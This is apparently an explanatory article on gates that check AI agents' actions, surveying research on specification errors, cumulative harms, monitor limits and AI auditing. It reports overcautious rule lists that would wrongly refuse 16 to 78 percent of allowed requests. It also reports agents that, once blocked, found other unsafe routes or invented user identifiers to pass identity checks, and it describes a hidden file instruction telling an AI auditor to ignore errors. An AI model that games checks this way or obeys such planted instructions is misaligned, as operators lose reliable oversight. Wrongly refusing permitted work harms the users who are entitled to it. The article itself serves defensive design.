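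The researchers also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to find out what each contributes, as Wu and colleagues did with LoopHarness.

| Part removed | What the part does | Unsafe actions that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| Image comparison | Exposes text disguised as other text | 100% of attacks of this kind |
| Comparison of the screen-reader description with the page | Exposes invented page elements | 25% of attacks of this kind |
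| All evidence programs but one | Lets one program contradict another | 40% of attacks that relied on a false belief |
| Labels for the source of evidence | Stops untrusted text from counting as authority | 100% |
| All or some of the required facts | Links each action to the evidence it needs | 100% |
| Independent evidence, with the agent's model supplying its own | Keeps the agent from vouching for itself | 100% |

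The first two rows concern the repairs. The paper calls all four necessary, but reports what happened without the repair for only two of them. The last three results come from a replay of 4,805 unsafe tasks. The replay assumed that the evidence programs' answers were correct, so these results test only the gate's logic.

The whole system also ran 200 tasks end to end. It completed all 60 harmless tasks and allowed none of the 140 unsafe ones. The rule of three, applied to the unsafe tasks alone, gives an upper bound of about 2 percent on the rate of wrongful passes.

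### A correct gate with a wrong list

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that their shield refuses every request on its forbidden list if it receives accurate data. But the proof takes the list as given, so inspecting the shield's code won't reveal a legitimate request that somebody listed by mistake.

To measure how common such mistakes are, they used five public access policies that exist both as English descriptions and as formal rules. One of the researchers read only the English and wrote the list. Of the 23 entries that faithfully restated an explicit restriction, 16 would have refused something that the formal rules allow. For example, one sentence lets "only" the sales department view invoices, but a later rule lets auditors read them too. Three Claude models did the same without seeing the formal rules, and 63 of their 109 entries of this kind were wrong.

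Only two of the policies contained explicit restrictions. On these two, the unchecked lists would have refused 16 to 78 percent of the requests the policies allow. An operator could mistake these refusals for caution, which is another reason to include harmless cases in every test.

Twelve of the models' 113 entries had the opposite fault and applied to no request. One restricted "registered private receivers", but every private receiver in the data was unregistered. Such an entry never causes a wrongful refusal, so it would pass a test that checks only for those. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also require each entry to cover at least one possible request.

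They checked the entries against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, and the whole check took about a tenth of a second. A random sample would have been much less reliable. If an entry is wrong for 400 of 600,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has a 51 percent chance of missing the error.

This method requires a correct formal policy, and many companies have their policy only in English. The invoice company could instead apply each proposed rule to last year's payments and have an employee look at every legitimate payment that the rule would have refused.

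### A reviewer's checklist

1. Find the written claim, and check that the test could have proved it false.
2. Ask who decided the right answers, and whether they did so before the gate ran.
3. Look for near misses of every rule, for missing and empty records, and for harmless cases.
4. Read the rates of wrongful passes and wrongful refusals separately, and find out what happened to cases that ended in an error.
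5. For a zero, divide 3 by the number of independent bad cases. Count near-identical attacks as one.
6. Check whether anyone attacked the final version with new defects, knowledge of the code and many attempts.
7. For each wrongful pass, ask which written rule the action broke. If it broke none, review the rules and the label before changing the code.
8. Test the lists, registers and evidence programs that the gate relies on, and look for ways round the gate.

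## What can pass the gate and still be wrong

Suppose the chair gate has passed every test on that checklist. Its code is correct, nobody has stolen a key or altered a record, and the order for $4,000 worth of chairs is genuine. When the supplier's van arrives at the warehouse, the driver asks the clerk to sign the delivery note before unloading. The clerk signs, and the driver leaves with the chairs still in the van.

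The draft passes every check on the gate's list, and all three auditors, who have read the same papers, raise no objections. The gate releases the payment and is still sound, because the written rule requires only a signed note. The comment beside that line of the code says "goods received", but the gate cannot verify that the goods arrived.

The clerk can fairly be described as a part of the trusted base that failed, but listing the clerk as trusted doesn't help the gate detect when the clerk's attention lapses. In this case the payment passed because a record was false. A payment can also pass because the rule is wrong, because the harm appears only when many correct payments add up, or because the agents have learned what the gate accepts. The hidden violations in LoopHarness, which fit the declared scope but not the operator's intent, are of the same kind.

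### Rules that do not say what their authors meant

The chair gate's own rule contains such a fault. It refuses to pay if no delivery note for the order carries the clerk's signature. Suppose ten of the twenty chairs arrive, the clerk correctly signs for ten, and the proposer drafts a payment of 4,000 dollars. There is a signed note for the order, so the gate pays in full. The authors meant that the company should have received whatever it pays for, but they wrote that it should have received something. A better rule is

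> payments already released + draft amount ≤ unit price × quantity on signed delivery notes

With ten chairs at 200 dollars each, the right-hand side is 2,000, so the gate rejects the draft. The new rule also blocks the duplicate invoice for half the chairs, because 2,000 + 2,000 is more than 2,000. Until now, only an auditor could catch that duplicate. Tests that compared the gate with its old rule would not have exposed the fault, because the gate followed that rule correctly.

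AI models that write formal rules make many mistakes of this kind. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. In one benchmark it cites, models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o produced well-formed PDDL 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations meant the same as the description. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, and the Claude models in Ren's experiment made far fewer translation errors, though their task was probably easier.

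Better models will lower the error rate, but they don't change how an error gets through. Software can confirm that a formula is grammatical and that a system obeys it, but neither check tests whether the formula expresses what its author meant. Dantas and colleagues call the result false assurance, because both checks can pass even when the system doesn't do what the author intended.

Some tools try to reduce such errors by asking the author whenever a requirement is ambiguous, and others by splitting a complicated requirement into simpler parts before translating it. For the chairs, a tool might ask whether one signed note should release the whole amount, which any employee could answer. But the tool has to detect the ambiguity first. No study in the review reported an error rate below 10 percent for open-ended tasks.

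In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider describes how software engineers usually check a formal rule. They work out what it implies, run it through scenarios, and look for results that nobody wanted. He also points out that a rule is only as good as the definitions of its terms. A ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if "sending" covers every way to send a message, including those deep in the system. Similarly, a rule about payments would miss a proposer that can order chairs on credit, because the company would owe the money before a draft reached the gate.

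### Records that are false at the source

Cryptography can protect a record only once somebody has created it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* calls one form of this problem the source-integrity gap. Its example is a trading agent that must prove that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. The agent first makes a cryptographic commitment to a number, which hides the number from everyone else and prevents the agent from changing it later. It then proves that the committed number is at most 10 million. If the real order is for $12.5 million but the agent commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid because it covers only the committed number.

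One response is to keep the number away from the agent. A program next to the order system writes the proof, and the order system signs the commitment. A stronger version runs that program in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. The statement contains a hash of the commitment and the request, and the proof depends on a hash of the statement. This prevents anyone from combining a genuine proof with a statement about another program. The design has passed its tests with a simulated signing authority, but not yet on real protected hardware.

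The enclave's statement certifies which program produced the commitment, but not what data that program received. Some enclaves have no network connection and receive everything through the surrounding computer, which may be hostile. The program must therefore open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and its code must include a fixed method for verifying that the other end is the real order system. The surrounding computer can then delay or block the data, but can't read or alter it.

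This chain of evidence goes back only as far as the order system. If an employee typed in the wrong amount, every later step preserves it. For the chairs, the first record is the clerk's signature, and no later protection can show that the van was still full.

It helps to check the world a second time. The company could ask the employee who ordered the chairs to confirm that they are in the office, or wait 30 days before paying so that somebody has time to notice if they are missing. A second record is useful only if it comes from a separate source, for the same reason that auditors who read one source fail together. The carrier's website may list the chairs as delivered, but if that listing is based on the signature on the driver's tablet, both records would contain the same mistake.

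### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the company requires a second manager to approve any order above 5,000 dollars, and an agent that needs 12,000 dollars of furniture places three orders for 4,000 each. Every order follows the rule, but the agent has made a 12,000 dollar purchase without the second approval that the rule was meant to ensure.

A gate can prevent this if it keeps a running total. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, which a gate can enforce with one counter per recipient per day. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a similar remedy on an agent with access to a user's calendar. Without a guard, the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. A guard that compared each action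 with the purpose of the task hardly helped, and the agent still disclosed too much in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model never disclosed too much, even without a guard.

Totals are harder to judge when the harm concerns a whole population. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove with a counterexample that every lending agent can pass its own fairness check while their decisions together break a fairness rule. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so the agents are less certain about its members. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

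> adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Suppose λ is 0.3, the agent approves adjusted scores of 0.45 or above, and uncertainty is 0.30 for applicants with long histories and 0.65 for those with short ones. If an applicant from each group has an estimate of 0.60, their adjusted scores are 0.51 and 0.405, so the agent approves the first and rejects the second. The agent still passes the fairness check every time, because the check requires only that applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision, but the group with short histories receives fewer loans.

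The counterexample would produce the same gap with a single lender and a single model. The accompanying simulation adds interaction, with 200 lending components adjusting their penalties in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 with no violations of the local check. Because the simulation was set up to push the penalties upward, it shows that local checks can miss such a drift, but it doesn't show how fast real lenders would drift.

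The proposed fix is to measure the gap across the whole population and reduce the agents' authority when it exceeds a limit. In the simulation, this kept the gap at 0.052, just above the limit of 0.05. The simulated monitor measured the gap exactly and immediately, whereas a real bank would have to work with uncertain group labels and delays. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues leave the question of what the fix costs the business for later study.

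The invoice company could do something similar with payment times. If its terms allow 60 days and the agents pay large suppliers after 10 days and small ones after 59, every payment is on time. A program can compute the two averages and flag the difference, but somebody still has to decide whether it is unfair or has a good reason, such as missing order numbers on the small suppliers' invoices.

### Agents that learn to satisfy the test

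Each refusal gives an agent information about what the gate accepts. Dantas and colleagues studied agents that handled transactions under written policies. A guard blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents found other unsafe routes or made up user identifiers to get past an identity check. The finding comes from a single study in one kind of setting and needs replication.

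The chair gate would stop an invented order number, because it looks the number up. It is weaker where a rule only requires something to exist. For example, every auditor must submit a signed report, but a one-word report is enough to pass. If the company requires 200 words, an auditor can write them without opening the invoice. An agent can also move a doubtful claim out of the fields that a program checks and into free text. Gupta's checks on credit card recommendations did not cover free text.

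Training can strengthen such habits without any intent to deceive. Suppose the company trains its purchasing agent to get as many payments as possible through the gate, and the agent also chooses the carrier. One carrier's drivers ask for a signature before unloading, so its signed notes arrive sooner and fewer of its deliveries fail for missing paperwork. Training would then favour that carrier, even though its vans sometimes leave without unloading the goods.

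Agents have less reason to try to bypass the gate if the system offers them a permitted action. In another study in the review, a system called Agent-C replaced forbidden tool calls with permitted ones instead of only blocking them. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and its score for useful work rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. However, an agent can follow every written rule and still defeat the purpose of the rules.

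To find such cases, the company has to check some payments directly against the purpose. It could pick 20 of its 200 weekly payments at random, go to the warehouse and count what arrived. If four of the 200 are bad each week, the sample has about a 35 percent chance of including at least one in a given week and about a 99 percent chance over ten weeks. This check finds the problem only after the money has gone, and it works only if the agents can't predict which payments will be checked.

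### What a gate cannot enforce in principle

Schneider studied every mechanism that watches a system's steps and stops the system before it breaks a policy. This includes reference monitors, firewalls and most gates. Such a mechanism knows what has happened so far in the run it is watching, but not what will happen next or what would have happened in a different run. He proved that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets this condition:

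If a run violates the policy, some finite beginning of the run already violates it, and nothing later can repair the violation.

The condition follows from how the mechanism works. It checks one run at a time, so the policy must be about single runs. It has to act at a particular moment, so a violation must show up after a finite number of steps. It also can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will fix it, because the run might stop there.

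| Rule for the invoice team | Can the gate enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay each supplier at most 10,000 dollars a day. | Yes | The running total shows the violation before the money leaves. |
| Pay only after a signed delivery note. | Yes | The record shows whether the note exists. |
| Every payment eventually leads to a delivery. | No | However long the company has waited, the chairs may still come. |
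| Every payment leads to a delivery within 30 days. | No, but it can raise an alarm | The gate can't stop the clock or make the supplier deliver. |
| Messages to one supplier don't depend on a rival's secret prices. | Not exactly | One message doesn't show what the agent would have written if the prices had been different. |

Schneider uses a similar example from online trade. Once a seller has taken payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing. Companies avoid this problem by paying after delivery. A gate can enforce that rule, but it then depends on somebody's record of the delivery, which is why the clerk's signature matters.

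Ray proves that a gate which must decide before an irreversible action has the same kind of limit. It cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come and the money is gone. If it refuses, it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

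The last row of the table concerns information flow, which Pandey and colleagues studied in agents. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user's busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers a slot at ten. In another, the same hour is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers eleven. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable by itself, but the assistant's choice between them depends on why the user is busy.

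Some violations consist of a difference between two runs, and a monitor that examines single runs provably cannot catch them without false alarms. Any single run complies when taken alone, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run can never flag any run, however intelligent the monitor is.

An experiment with nine language models fits the proof. When the models judged the assistant's actions one at a time, eight never blocked a run in 30 trials. The ninth blocked 3 runs, but it also blocked 1 in 30 harmless trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight recognised the leak in all 30 trials and the other in 17. If an agent's answers vary at random, even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, since two offers may differ by chance.

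A company that wants to detect such leaks must therefore compare runs, either live or in a later audit, or accept false alarms. It can also prevent leaks by controlling what the agent sees. If the agent that writes to the chair supplier never receives the rival's prices, its messages can't depend on them. But the company then loses whatever good use the agent would have made of the information.

Rice's theorem sets another limit, which matters when agents write programs as well as payment drafts. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever pay an unregistered account. For any program A, we could write a new program that first runs A in isolation, where A can't reach the bank, and then pays an unregistered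 account. The new program makes that payment exactly when A finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. It still allows a gate that rejects every program submitted without a proof of safety, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. Such a gate is sound, but it also rejects harmless programs for which nobody has found a proof. More simply, the invoice team can run an agent's script without access to the bank, so that each payment the script proposes still has to pass the gate.

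In the case of the missing chairs, the gate lacked a fact that even unlimited computing speed could not have supplied. Neither theorem applies, because the problem did not involve an endless run or an impossible calculation.

### The dispute over questions of meaning

Designers disagree about what to do with questions that have no structural test. One approach is to narrow what agents may do until structural tests cover all of it. The invoice company could let its agents buy only catalogue goods with fixed prices and countable units. Agents could then buy chairs but not the consultant's 6,000-dollar report on office layout, so an employee would handle that purchase from start to finish.

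Ray's results apply when a company doesn't narrow the task. If a rule depends on meaning, such as whether an email contains personal information, the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missing bad actions and blocking good ones, and no combination of judges using only that information can beat it. A panel of three models that read only the consultant's report is therefore limited by what the report contains. Adding a fourth model that reads the same report can at best bring the panel closer to that limit, while also showing the models the company's original request may improve the best possible trade-off. The error rates can also change once the gate is running, because blocked agents propose different actions from those in the test.

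The objection to narrowing is that it gives up much of the work companies want agents to do. Narrowing also often moves a judgement instead of removing it. If the gate releases the consultant's payment once the department head has signed, the gate's test is structural, but the department head still has to judge the report. A busy manager may sign without reading it, as the clerk signed without looking.

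The other approach accepts judgement by people or AI and tries to make it accountable. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system for checking material that its owner wants to keep private, such as a company's source code. An AI auditor runs in protected hardware and inspects the files. The outside party may ask the auditor only a limited number of questions, and the auditor may answer only true, false, unsure or error. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to copy the code.

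Before the audit starts, the owner commits to a hash of every file. Both sides then sign a hash chain that records each request from the auditor and each reply from the owner, so the owner can't swap a file midway or later deny having shown it. The owner can still hide an instruction in a file telling the auditor to ignore errors, and Rowstron concedes that this may lead to a false clean verdict. But the instruction would remain in the signed record as evidence that a court or later auditor could find.

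Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking five questions about each. Two of the questions asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When the auditor's questions came from a randomly chosen wrong paper, the answer to both was correctly no in all 21 cases. The other three questions asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have changed these answers, since the code was the same, but 18 of the 63 changed.

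Rowstron also gave a second AI tool full access to the code and asked it to review the verdicts. It agreed on the two questions about the paper but disputed 11 of the other answers or the reasons for them. In one project, the auditor had found the code complete, while the second tool reported that the source files were empty shells. Both tools ran on Google's Gemini models, so their agreement is weak evidence, and nobody checked every answer by hand.

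These tests only simulated the protected hardware, and the language model ran on Google's servers, outside the protection. With real hardware, the signature would show which auditor program ran, which files it was given and what it output, but not whether the answer was right. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* likewise says that a system can fix and record what went into a judgement and what came out, but can't make the judgement itself provable. It adds that generating a proof that a mid-sized language model ran correctly takes about 15 minutes, compared with 6.2 milliseconds for its own proofs about amounts. Even a fast proof of this kind would show only that the model gave this answer, which could still be wrong.

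A signed record of the audit of the consultant's report is still worth having, because the company can later find out which pages the auditor read and hold the consultant to them, but it is a poor reason to release 6,000 dollars that the company can't get back. The company can combine the two approaches by using structural rules to limit the loss from a wrong judgement. It could agree to pay 2,000 dollars when the auditors approve the report and the rest after the department has worked with it for a month, and have the gate cap total payments that rest on AI judgement at 10,000 dollars a month. Even if an attacker controlled every auditor, the loss from such payments could not exceed the cap, and the money could go only to a registered supplier with a genuine order. Some losses can't be capped this way. If an agent's proposal to delete the only copy of an archive is wrongly approved, the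 whole archive is lost, so it is safer not to give agents the ability to delete it.
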